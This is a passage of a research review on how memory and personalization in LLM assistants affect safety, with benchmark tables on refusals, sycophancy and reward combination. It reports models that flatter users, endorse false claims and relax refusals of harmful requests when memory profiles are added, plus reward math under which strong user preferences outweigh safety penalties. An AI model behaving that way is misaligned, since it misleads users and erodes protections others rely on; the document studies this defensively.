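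| Memory system | Before the remedy | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7 | 19.6 |
| MemU | 28.5 | 19.4 |
| A-mem | 29.7 | 24.1 |

The average reduction is about 27%. MemOS and MemU still answered questions about the user's past roughly as well as before. A-mem got much worse at this, and its score for word overlap with the correct answers fell from 24.4 to 15.3.

Guo and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that intent legitimation causes most of the loss. The numbers don't really support this, because with two of the three systems the remedy made the model safer than it was with no memory. On the requests written to fit each user, it cut A-mem's rate from 35% to about 15%, compared with 28% for the model with no memory. A remedy that only canceled the influence of the memories would have returned the rate to 28%. The instructions for writing the reminder also list many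 kinds of content that call for refusal, including expressions of hopelessness, so a good part of the gain probably comes from making the model more cautious in general. The main results don't include how many harmless requests the model refused with the reminder, and turning away someone who feels hopeless could itself do harm.

### When knowing the user makes advice safer

In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios about health, money, relationships and other sensitive topics, half from Reddit posts and half synthetic. Each pairs a question with a profile of up to ten attributes, such as age, profession, mental health and current emotion. In one, the user asks whether it is selfish to sometimes want everything to stop. A sympathetic answer about needing a break suits a 27-year-old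 joking about work, but could be disastrous for a 19-year-old who is considering suicide.

Six models answered each question with and without the profile. GPT-4o then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for sensitivity to risk, empathy and how well they fitted the user. The average score rose from 2.79 without the profile to 4.00 with it, a 43.2% improvement.

PENGUIN and PS-Bench measure different things, so both results can be true. Wu and colleagues scored how well advice suits a vulnerable person, while Guo and colleagues scored whether a model refuses requests that are harmful whoever makes them. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It tests safety for particular users and leaves out categories such as hate speech, which a model shouldn't produce for anyone. For example, good advice about fasting depends on whether the user has had an eating disorder,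 but a model should refuse to help any user commit fraud.

The scoring favors answers written with the profile. GPT-4o saw the full profile even when it judged answers from a model that hadn't, and a model can't account for a chronic illness it hasn't been told about. The 43.2% therefore mostly measures how much the missing information mattered, and is weak evidence of how many people would come to harm. GPT-4o's scores did correlate closely with human scores on a sample of 350 cases (r = 0.92).

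A system may need only a few facts to get much of this benefit. In a sample of 1,000 scenarios, the average score was 3.12 with no profile. Telling the model only the user's gender raised it to 3.33, while telling it only about the user's mental health raised it to 3.97. Emotional state and a history of self-harm were nearly as useful. But people may be especially reluctant to let a company store facts like these.

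Wu and colleagues therefore propose asking users for this information when it matters. For each of a range of scenarios, their system, RAISE, searches in advance for the order of questions that most improves the answers. When a new user asks something, RAISE looks up a similar scenario and asks its questions one at a time. After each reply, the model judges whether it has enough information to answer safely. This raised the average score from 2.86 to 3.77 without retraining, and users were asked 2.7 questions on average. In principle, a provider could discard the replies after the conversation.

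The two benchmarks come closest to conflicting on self-harm. A PENGUIN profile can state that the user has a history of self-harm, and models given this information gave better advice. Guo and colleagues, however, expect memories of distress to make a request for a suicide method look like a sincere attempt to cope, so that the model responds with understanding when it should refuse. An answer could be gentle and well suited to the user but still contain dangerous information. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to score the same answers for both suitability to the user and dangerous content, which neither team did.

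### Agreement with false claims

Memory also affects honesty, and OpenAI saw signs of this in GPT-4o. In the largest controlled test so far, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) used a single measure to compare three possible sources of sycophancy.

Many earlier tests simply counted agreement, which penalized models for agreeing with true claims. The Meta team built a "validity-aware" grader that uses a label for each claim the user makes, such as valid, invalid, contested, or impossible to verify. It places the model's response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. A response counts as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction. The grader matched the majority human label on 275 of 299 examples, and experts' judgments on 92.9% of another 99.

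Bhattacharjee and colleagues created SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 test messages written for 953 synthetic users. Each message invites the model to agree with a doubtful claim. The messages vary in subject, stakes, type of pressure (such as flattery or an appeal to authority) and how open the user seems to disagreement. The researchers put different kinds of context before the same messages and tested 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. The table shows the change in the rate of inappropriate agreement, in percentage points, compared with no added context.

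| Context | Change |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user, directly before the message | +6.97 |
| The same profile, followed by a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The same profile, followed by a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| Long technical conversation | −1.45 |

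The last two rows report the kind of control that PS-Bench lacks. They suggest that a profile causes harm partly because it describes the right person, not just because it adds text. Describing the right person can't be the only cause, because a personal conversation increased agreement even when it came from a different user.

Without any context, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 34.2% for users who seemed closed to disagreement, 16.6% for those in the middle and 14.0% for the most open. Those figures imply an overall rate of roughly 22%, so the matching profile increased inappropriate agreement by about a third. The increase was nearly the same for high-stakes claims (6.99 percentage points) and medium-stakes ones (6.94).

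All 14 models became more sycophantic with the matching profile, but the increase was only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Giving a model a profile therefore need not make it much more sycophantic.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of how often the problem occurs in real products. The users are synthetic, the messages are meant to provoke agreement, and each profile is an accurate paragraph placed where it has the most influence. The validity labels stay the same in every condition, although a profile could sometimes make agreement more reasonable, for example by confirming something the user says about their own life.

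#### Context compared with training

The Meta study also used its grader to look for sycophancy in training, starting with three public datasets in which people chose between answers. For each dataset, the table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
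|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the choices | Crowdworkers acting as users | Real users of an open website | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, both answers were most often equally agreeable. People preferred agreement slightly more often than not, but often when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple theory that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

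However, when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, they preferred the more agreeable answer far more often than the less agreeable one, while the gap for crowdworkers was only 3.4 points. This fits the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues that users' own ratings encourage more sycophancy than paid raters' do, at least in disputes where the user is in the wrong. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models and may differ in many other ways. Over all claims, the gap was smaller in Chatbot Arena than among the crowdworkers.

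The third source was the rubrics, or written instructions, that an AI judge follows to score answers during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 good-sounding values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. The prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. They also made a rubric favoring the opposite of each value. They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on each rubric's scores. The training method, GRPO, generates several answers to a request and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

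After 1,000 steps, models trained to favor the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, against 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The overall difference was 2.95 points. Every one of the 20 values showed an increase, the largest being 5.98 points for supportiveness. A model trained with a neutral rubric scored 37.9%, so favoring a value raised the rate by only about 2 points compared with ordinary training. Among 20 values picked at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

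The effect of a profile, 6.97 points, is more than twice that of the rubrics, but the comparison is loose. The rubric experiment used one small model, and its effect was still growing when training stopped, from 1.66 points at step 500 to 2.95 at step 1,000. The study of human choices didn't train a model. The two effects can also add up, since a provider may give a profile to a model that training has already made too agreeable.

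### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations from real users, whereas the evidence described so far comes from invented ones. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave this material to five models and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to other Reddit users. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

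The table shows how often this happened without context, and the estimated change in percentage points after adding either the raw conversations or a memory profile distilled from them.

| Model | No context | Change with raw conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
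| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much bigger effect than the full conversations it summarized, possibly because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer. Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the facts about the user. If so, a provider could reduce the problem just by rewording the instruction.

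GPT 5.1 is an encouraging but limited exception. Context did not make it more sycophantic, but it failed to mention any wrongdoing in 41% of answers even without context. The ten conflicts it was tested on were about everyday matters such as travel and eating habits, and it might respond differently to other subjects. In the Meta study, a matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in both GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2, which suggests that newer models in this family can also be affected.

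In Jain and colleagues' study, conversations with no personal content increased sycophancy in some models, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. In the Meta study, long conversations without personal content slightly reduced it. The filler text may explain the difference, because Jain and colleagues used chats about general facts and writing tasks, while Meta used mathematics, science and coding questions. Researchers need to test conversations without personal content before they can attribute a rise in sycophancy to personal information.

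The students also rated how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Adding their conversations made no overall difference. But the better a model could infer a student's politics, the more its explanations reflected that student's views, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when the inference was very accurate. This is harder to classify as a loss of honesty, because a model can mislead Ruth about a policy just by choosing which true facts to mention.

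### What a memory system leaves out

A memory system extracts short notes from a conversation rather than storing it as it happened. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) found in *Recalling Too Well* that this extraction can cause sycophancy by itself. In their benchmark, MIST, a simulated user states a misconception in one conversation and the assistant politely corrects it. Later, the model gets a multiple-choice question on the same subject. The benchmark counts how often the model chooses the answer that fits the user's misconception after having answered the question correctly without any context.

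The researchers compared giving the model the whole first conversation with giving it only the notes that Mem0, MemOS or Zep extracted from it. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched on moral dilemmas with a widely accepted answer.

| Model | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1 | 41.0 | 34.6 | 17.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6 | 40.2 | 22.3 | 15.9 |
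| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4 | 55.3 | 47.9 | 21.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2 | 69.8 | 61.1 | 31.8 |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1 | 46.7 | 30.6 | 17.3 |

Very little text can have this effect. On the moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 notes totaling 47 tokens, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from about 95% without context to 56%, where guessing would give 50%. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions. Sonnet 4.6 went from 3.0% to 6.8% with Mem0, and MiniMax did slightly better with MemOS than with the full conversation. The difference may arise because a model treats a note about someone's moral beliefs as a sign of which standards to apply, whereas a note that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA is wrong. Bensal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

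The results are good evidence that the notes omit the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the switch rate was almost the same whether the assistant had endorsed the user's moral view (43.7%) or firmly challenged it (42.1%). With Zep, which seems to keep more of what the assistant said, a challenge cut the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. The rate fell most when the user admitted the mistake, dropping to 6.9% with Mem0. Suppose Ruth once insisted that two drugs were safe together, and the assistant explained that they weren't. The notes would probably reflect the correction if she replied "I see, thanks for correcting me", but if she just closed the window, the system might store only her mistake.

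Presenting the full conversation to the model as a list of memories also raised the share of moral answers that switched, from 12.6% to 21.4%. Extracting notes from the conversation had a larger effect, raising the share to 27.7% even without that framing.

The same influence can also correct a model's mistakes. When a user had held the correct view and the model's first answer was wrong, memory systems led the model to the right answer on 72% to 87% of moral questions and 38% to 43% of scientific ones. The models seem to follow the view recorded in the notes whether or not it is correct.

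Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies on GPT-5.2 with Mem0 and checked each one on a separate test of how well the system remembers facts about users.

| Remedy | Moral answers that switched (%) | Memory test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 73.6 |
| Warn the model that memories may be opinions or mistakes | 26.5 | 72.6 |
| Include the assistant's messages when extracting notes | 20.3 | 75.2 |
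| Replace the notes with a summary of the conversation | 12.8 | 75.7 |

Even with the best remedy, the rate was about twice the 6.1% for the full conversation, but the result shows that most of the harm from memory can be avoided without losing its benefits. The last two remedies are prototypes. Including the assistant's messages often produced notes that attributed both the mistake and its correction to the user. The summaries couldn't resolve contradictions between old and new conversations, so they would probably get worse as a user's history grew.

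*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors and a university with PS-Bench, found similar effects in a broader test of excessive personalization. Memory lowered overall scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Much of that drop concerns answers that are repetitive or mention the user's life for no reason, which is irritating but not unsafe. The results on resistance to users' factual errors are more relevant here: GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 44 with it. Memory also made models more likely to confirm events that the user had never told them about.

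Hu and colleagues found that memory systems retrieve notes even when none are relevant, and that models give the notes more than twice as much attention per token as the question itself. Attention is only a rough guide to what influences an answer, but the retrieval problem is clear. Filtering or compressing the retrieved notes only partly solved the problem and often made the model worse at using memory when it should.

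No memory system in these studies is best for both harmlessness and honesty. Mem0 was the safest for most models in PS-Bench, but in MIST it caused the most sycophancy on moral questions for every model. Its brief notes may explain both results, since they contain fewer details that could excuse a harmful request but also leave out the assistant's corrections. A provider that tested only refusals could easily pick the system that harms honesty most.

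## Which safety rules should a user be able to change?

Researchers must decide which rules a user may change before they can measure whether personalization weakens safety training. For example, if the developer meant to let users choose whether the model swears, a model that starts swearing for a user who enjoys it has not lost any of its safety training.

### One standard for everyone

The main argument for giving all users the same rules is accountability. An auditor can test a single standard once, a regulator can hold the developer to it, and two people who ask the same question get the same treatment. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) presents this argument in order to answer it, including the worry that personalization would produce billions of systems that each fail in their own way. A published standard also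 helps people tell whether a model's behavior is a fault or a deliberate choice, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out. Users also can't loosen a uniform rule by lying about who they are.

The usual objection is that a single standard is still somebody's choice. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, a model trained on the average will be direct with everyone. Gârbacea also cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 proof that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet every condition on a short list of reasonable ones. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to reward models, and uses it only to argue that no way of averaging people's preferences is neutral.

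This is a good argument for letting people choose how long their answers are, since Ruth's short answers don't harm anyone else, but a poor one for letting them choose whether the model helps with fraud. Fraud harms its victim no matter which user asked for help, so the same rule has to apply to everyone, even if people arrive at it imperfectly. Gârbacea accepts this and wants to personalize only part of the model's behavior.

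### Personal choice within fixed bounds

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues defended personalization within bounds in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. Gârbacea's version sorts behaviors into three groups.

| Category | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate to personalize | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise | Follow the user |
| Needs safeguards | Value-laden topics, sensitive content, vulnerable people, emotional situations | Personalize only with transparency, user control and a way to contest the result |
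| Must stay universal | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, misinformation, content that harms others | Ignore the user's preference |

The table is based on the principle that users may change only behavior that mainly affects themselves, but two of its fixed rules don't quite fit. Gârbacea requires factual accuracy for every user, even though a false compliment about Ruth's watercolors affects hardly anyone except Ruth. Gârbacea also keeps a fixed rule against content that could harm the user. Both rules may be right, but they need another justification, perhaps that people can't meaningfully agree to be misled about something they don't know.

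Whether a preference concerns style or safety also depends on the subject. "No warnings" is a matter of style when Ruth asks for a soup recipe, but a matter of safety when she asks about combining two drugs. A developer could turn fixed bounds into constraints on training, but only after settling cases like this. Gârbacea suggests settling them through open deliberation, as legal systems do when they make rules for people with different values, but doesn't say who would deliberate. Bounds also don't fully resolve the worry about accountability, because somebody still has to check that each personalized system stays inside them.

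### When the same answer is safe for one person only

Some researchers doubt that an answer can be safe or unsafe in itself. In the PENGUIN benchmark, for example, a sympathetic reply that suited one tired worker could have been disastrous for someone considering suicide. *Beyond a Global Norm* (Diaconescu, Slănină et al., 2026) similarly describes safety as a judgment about speaker, audience and context. If this view is right, a developer who wants a model to be equally safe for everyone has to let its answers differ between users.

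Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *PALETTE*, put part of this idea into a definition. Let X be the set of all possible requests, R_G the requests that the general safety rules permit, and R_U the requests that are legitimate for a particular user U. Every request then belongs to exactly one of three groups:

- **Safe:** R_G ∩ R_U, the requests that are acceptable both in general and for this user.
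- **Allowed:** R_U \ R_G, the requests that break the general rules but are legitimate for this user.
- **Disallowed:** X \ R_U, everything that isn't legitimate for this user, even if the general rules permit it.

An ideal model answers requests that are both safe and allowed, and refuses the rest. Ines is a hypothetical hospital toxicologist whose employer has confirmed her job to the provider. She is recovering from an eating disorder and has asked the model not to help her diet. Suppose the general rules bar questions about lethal doses.

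| Request | Do the general rules permit it? | For Ines | For Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to treat mild food poisoning | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| What blood level of a painkiller is lethal | No | Allowed | Disallowed |
| A plan for a five-day fast | Yes | Disallowed | Safe |
| How to poison a colleague without detection | No | Disallowed | Disallowed |

The provider intends personalization to let the model tell Ines the lethal level, but if the model tells Ruth, its safety training has eroded. Planning a fast for Ines would also be a safety failure, but testing with a standard set of harmful requests would never reveal it, because the request is harmless for most people.

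The definition takes R_U as given, so it leaves open who decides what goes into it. If Ruth could add any request to her own set, nothing the model did for her would count as erosion. Fixed bounds add the condition that some requests belong to nobody's set. The definition also covers only whether the model answers or refuses, so it can't describe flattery, a missing warning, or the many PENGUIN questions that a model should answer for everyone but in different ways.

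In practice, a model seldom has enough information about the user, and what it has may be false. Giving an overly careful answer to someone who wrongly appears vulnerable is less serious than helping a murderer who wrongly appears to be a toxicologist. It therefore seems reasonable to let weak evidence make a model more careful and to require strong evidence before it becomes less careful. However, someone who once mentioned depression could then find the model guarded about ordinary subjects for years.

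### An experiment with offensive language

Offensive language is a natural candidate for personal choice, and Diaconescu and colleagues tested how well a model can adapt to individual tolerance for it. They used PRISM, the dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers, in which users also rated each answer from 0 to 100. An automatic classifier, Perspective API, scored the answers for general toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. A user's sensitivity in each category is the average toxicity of the answers that user rated, with more weight on the answers the user disliked:

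sensitivity = sum of (dislike × toxicity) / sum of dislike, where dislike = 1 − rating/100

Suppose one user gives 80 points to an answer with toxicity 0.1 and 20 points to an answer with toxicity 0.3. The dislikes are 0.2 and 0.8, so the user's sensitivity is 0.26. Another user gives 50 points each to answers with toxicity 0.3 and 0.5. That user's sensitivity is 0.40, although the ratings show no objection to toxicity. The measure therefore partly depends on which answers people happened to see, as Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge.

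The researchers then steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in seven ways without changing its weights. For 200 prompts, each run three times, they measured the gap between the toxicity scores of the model's answer and those of the answer the user had liked best. The table shows how much each method reduced this gap, and the last column shows whether the improvement fell in the categories to which each user was most sensitive.

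| Method | How it steers the model | Reduction (%) | Fitted to the individual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | Puts a safety instruction and three examples before the request | 47.4 | Close to chance |
| PCAA | Shifts the model's internal activations | 34.6 | Yes |
| CGD | Makes next words less likely if a classifier scores them as toxic | 33.6 | Yes |
| CRR-L₁ | Picks one of eight finished answers | 31.2 | Yes |
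| EADS | Compares continuations in a desirable and a toxic style | 28.9 | Close to chance |
| CRR-M | Picks one of eight answers, allowing for overlap between categories | 28.5 | Yes |
| PBPO | Has another model rewrite the request | 28.4 | Close to chance |

The method with the largest improvement mostly made the model more polite to everyone. A provider that looked only at the average would probably choose this method and believe it had personalized the model. Some of the differences are also unreliable. In an earlier validation run, EADS reduced the distance by only 2% at the setting used in the main test.

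URIAL also had the lowest score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge, while EADS kept the most knowledge and wrote the most fluent text. Steering harder can damage fluency without any benefit. When the researchers set CGD to three times the strength they eventually chose, perplexity (a measure of how unnatural the text is) rose from 2.6 to 11.7, and the reduction in distance fell from 34% to 31%.

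The averages also hid differences between groups. PBPO helped overall but moved answers further from the preferences of mixed-race users. URIAL worked well for white and mixed-race users, and CGD for Asian and Hispanic users. EADS did best for people aged 18 to 24 and over 65, and less well for those aged 55 to 64. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since only 200 prompts were spread over groups of unequal size, and Diaconescu and colleagues urge caution. But a provider would still need to check such groups separately before offering the setting to everyone.

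One of their examples shows how hard it is to adjust tone alone. Asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion, the unsteered model gave an answer that focused on conquest and violence. For a user sensitive to identity attacks, CGD produced an answer about compassion and tolerance. The toxicity scores came much closer to the user's preference, but the content changed along with the tone, so two users could form different beliefs about Islam. Gârbacea's framework would let users choose the emphasis while keeping the facts fixed, which is difficult when changing the emphasis changes what a reader concludes. The experiment didn't measure whether steering affected refusals of dangerous requests.

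### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

OpenAI publishes its intended rules in a document called the Model Spec. Its March 2026 explanation describes three levels of authority.

| Kind of rule | Who can change it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules | Neither users nor the developers who build on the model | Limits on contributing to catastrophes, direct physical harm or lawbreaking |
| User-level defaults | Users, but only with an explicit instruction | Truthfulness, objectivity |
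| Guidelines | Users, even through indirect cues | Tone, style |

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The new version is structured around five values, including minimizing harm and being faithful to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. The new version drops most of the detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences more closely, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). It also adds guidance that a model should use memories without overgeneralizing from them or letting them override the details of a request.

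The set of rules that users can change may differ between versions. In October, OpenAI changed its rule on controlling and communicating side effects from one that nobody could override to a default that users can override. A tester using the old list would count some permitted behavior as a sign of weakened safety training.

The requirement of an explicit instruction matters most for personalization, because memories, ratings and per-user training mostly work through indirect cues. OpenAI's rule allows these cues to change the model's tone with Ruth, but not how truthful it is with her. If a stored profile makes the model agree with her false claims, that counts as erosion under the rule, even though she could have asked for agreement openly. By this standard, the rise in sycophancy that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in OpenAI's models is a fault, even if some users like agreement.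 OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully match the Spec.

Anthropic relies less on rules. *Claude’s new constitution* describes "hard constraints" for a few especially high-stakes behaviors that Claude should never engage in, so no user can lift them. Elsewhere, Anthropic wants the model to understand the reasons behind its guidance and apply them with judgment, because people can't foresee every situation a rule will cover. Anthropic grants that firm rules make a model more predictable and easier to test. Without them, erosion of safety training is harder to identify, because a tester who sees Claude answer two users differently has to decide whether the difference was good judgment.

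### When a user asks for flattery

Suppose Ruth has written a poem and asks for nothing but praise. OpenAI's rules presumably allow this because she asked for it explicitly. OpenAI gives a similar example of a user who asks the model to insult them for fun. Gârbacea's framework seems to forbid the praise if it includes false statements about the poem, even if Ruth wants them. Anthropic's Amanda Askell says in Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that telling people something hard to hear can be a way of caring for them.

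OpenAI's approach is more sensible for the poem, because Ruth knows that she asked for praise and can discount it. That no longer holds once the system saves "likes encouragement" to memory. Suppose she asks three months later whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant, and the model responds with enthusiasm. She has probably forgotten the poem and takes the enthusiasm for the model's honest opinion. A request for flattery should therefore expire when the conversation ends, or at least never carry over to a question where the user needs the truth.

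### Verified professionals

Tan and colleagues give the example of a question about a Nipah virus sample, which could be a security risk if a layperson asks it but routine if a vaccine researcher does. They assume that the provider has checked the user's credentials before any rule changes. A note in memory that the user is a "retired nurse" doesn't verify those credentials, since the user could have made it up or the memory system could have misread a remark about the user's sister.

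Even real credentials establish only who someone is, not why they are asking or whether a colleague has borrowed the account. The exception should therefore cover only the subjects the job requires. It also isn't really the user's choice. Neither users nor outside developers can override OpenAI's hard rules, so a researcher who needed something those rules block would have to get it from OpenAI. A provider could also offer a separate model. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* covers its general-access models, and Anthropic says that some of its specialized models don't fully fit it.

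### People who can't judge their own vulnerability

Personal choice works worst for people whose judgment is impaired. Someone in a manic episode may sincerely want a model that stops questioning their plans, and may rate it highly afterward. Gârbacea puts vulnerable people in the category that needs safeguards, but one of those safeguards is user control, which is unreliable for someone in that state.

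Mowshowitz quotes a passage of the new Spec on a milder form of the problem. OpenAI wants the model to consider how users might feel after more thought, for instance about an angry email, and to mention this to them. But the model shouldn't treat its guess about their eventual decision as one they have already made. This respects people's independence and is probably enough for an angry email, but a person in a crisis may just dismiss the reminder.

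OpenAI adds stricter safeguards for users under 18 based on age alone, without assessing each user's judgment. Adults in a crisis have no similar marker, so a system would have to infer their mental health from their conversations, which many people would resent. A provider could instead let users tighten a safety setting immediately but make them wait a few days to loosen it. This would protect some people during a crisis without anyone having to diagnose them. It would not stop memories or ratings from loosening the model's behavior, because that happens without the user changing a setting.

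## How can a personal reward and a safety reward be combined?

Once a developer has decided which rules users can't change, training has to enforce those rules while pursuing each user's preferences. The simplest method adds the personal reward and the safety reward together. Its main weakness is that a strong enough user preference can outweigh a fixed safety penalty. Most of the other methods either arrive at the same sum in a different way or try to fix this weakness.

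### A weighted sum

Let r_u(x, y) be user u's personal reward for response y to request x. Let s(x, y) be the safety reward, which is the same for everyone, and w the weight on it. If the developer trains on r_u + w × s with the usual KL penalty, the best policy is

π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp([r_u(x, y) + w × s(x, y)] / β)

Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request 99.9% of the time and gives one unsafe answer the other 0.1%. A user's personal reward model scores the unsafe answer 2 points above the refusal, perhaps because it is direct and has no warnings. The weighted safety reward scores it 1 point below the refusal. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the unsafe answer by exp((2 − 1)/0.2), which is about 148, so its probability rises to about 13%. The table shows the results for other values.

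| Personal reward gap in favor of the unsafe answer | Weighted safety penalty | Probability of the unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 96% |
| 2 | 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.0007% |
| 4 | 3 | 13% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.0007% |

A penalty of 3 practically eliminates the unsafe answer for the first user, but a second user with a gap of 4 gets it 13% of the time. Only the difference between the gap and the penalty matters. To keep every user's model at least as safe as the reference model, the penalty has to be at least as large as the largest user's gap, and a provider with millions of users doesn't know that number in advance.

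A larger β also helps. With a β of 1, a gap of 2 and a penalty of 1, the probability is only 0.27%. But a larger β limits all personalization equally. If Ruth's reward model prefers short answers by 2 points, a β of 1 raises her share of short answers from 50% to 88%, while a β of 0.2 raises it to nearly 100%.

### How large can a personal reward become?

Reward models usually learn from choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, which sets no upper limit on the gap between two answers' rewards. Even with a gap of 8, the formula predicts that the user will make the opposite choice 0.03% of the time. So if Ruth always picks the answer without warnings, a larger gap always fits her choices better, and training keeps widening the gap until something stops it.

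Regularization, which penalizes large scores during training, keeps the gap finite, but the gap still grows with the amount of data. With a regularization term of 0.05 times the square of the gap, six consistent choices produce a gap of about 3, and 600 produce one of about 6.8. A safety penalty of 5 would therefore protect Ruth in her first week but fail after a year of ratings. This could happen even if she never chose an unsafe answer, because her taste for unhedged answers may carry over to harmful requests.

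The gap is also larger for users who choose more consistently. Someone who picks the unhedged answer 73% of the time has a gap of 1, and someone who picks it 98% of the time has a gap of 4. The same safety weight therefore has the unintended effect of protecting less consistent users better than more consistent ones.

A developer can avoid this by capping the personal reward. If every score lies between −1 and 1, the gap between two answers can't exceed 2 for any user, so a penalty above 2 is enough for everybody. The cap barely limits personalization, because with β at 0.2 a gap of 2 is already enough to decide almost any harmless question of style. The safety reward still has to give the full penalty to every unsafe answer, including those that look harmless.

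#### Putting rewards on one scale

Another remedy is to rescale each reward before adding it. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCRS*, used a method called GDPO for this. For each reward, training subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, and only then takes a weighted sum:

combined score = sum over rewards of weight × (score − average) / standard deviation

A personal reward with a gap of 40 then counts no more than one with a gap of 4. Hao and colleagues wanted the method for a different reason. Their system recommends films and games, and its reward for matching recommendations from Reddit users is nearly always zero, so the denser rewards for safety and list length could have outweighed it.

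The safety reward in this system is personal because it penalizes recommendations that conflict with a user's sensitivity, such as a phobia of needles. Without training, 21.8% of the top five films suggested by Llama-3.1-8B conflicted with the user's sensitivity. Supervised fine-tuning on filtered lists produced most of the reduction, cutting this to 2.2%. GDPO then cut it to 1.2% and slightly improved the match with people's recommendations, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of rescaling from that of an extra round of training.

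Rescaling doesn't guarantee safety, because the result is still a weighted sum. Suppose 1% of the sampled answers are unsafe and the user's reward is high for exactly those answers. Rescaling gives these answers about +10 on the personal reward and −10 on the safety reward, and with equal weights the two cancel. Hao and colleagues' experiment doesn't include this conflict, because its users wanted to avoid the unsafe items.

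### Merged weights and preference pairs

Some methods combine the trained models instead of the rewards. Rewarded soups and personalized soups, both from 2023, start several copies of one model, train each copy on a different reward, and then average the weights:

merged weights = α × (weights trained on the personal reward) + (1 − α) × (weights trained on the safety reward)

In personalized soups, separate models are trained for preferences such as brevity or level of expertise, and the provider mixes the ones a user wants. A new user needs only new mixing proportions, not further training. The models share a starting point, and the method relies on them staying similar enough that their average still works.

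A slider that gives users more of their personal model necessarily gives them less of the safety model. As a rough approximation, suppose that the log-probability of each answer changes in proportion to how far the weights move. The merged policy is then proportional to π_ref × exp([α × r_u + (1 − α) × s] / β), so the two rewards are again combined in a weighted sum. For the user with a gap of 4 and a safety model trained with a penalty of 3, an even merge halves both numbers, and the unsafe answer has a probability of 1.2%. When the personal model's share is 75%, that probability is 99%. A safer design would put the full safety training into every model before merging, so that the slider only mixes styles, but there is no proof that averaging several safe models produces a safe one.

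Multi-objective direct preference optimization, or MODPO, skips the reinforcement learning. As in ordinary DPO, β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model stands in for the reward, which here is the combined one. The personal reward is what remains after subtracting w × s. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

P(user prefers A to B) = σ(β × [difference in log-ratios] − w × [s(A) − s(B)])

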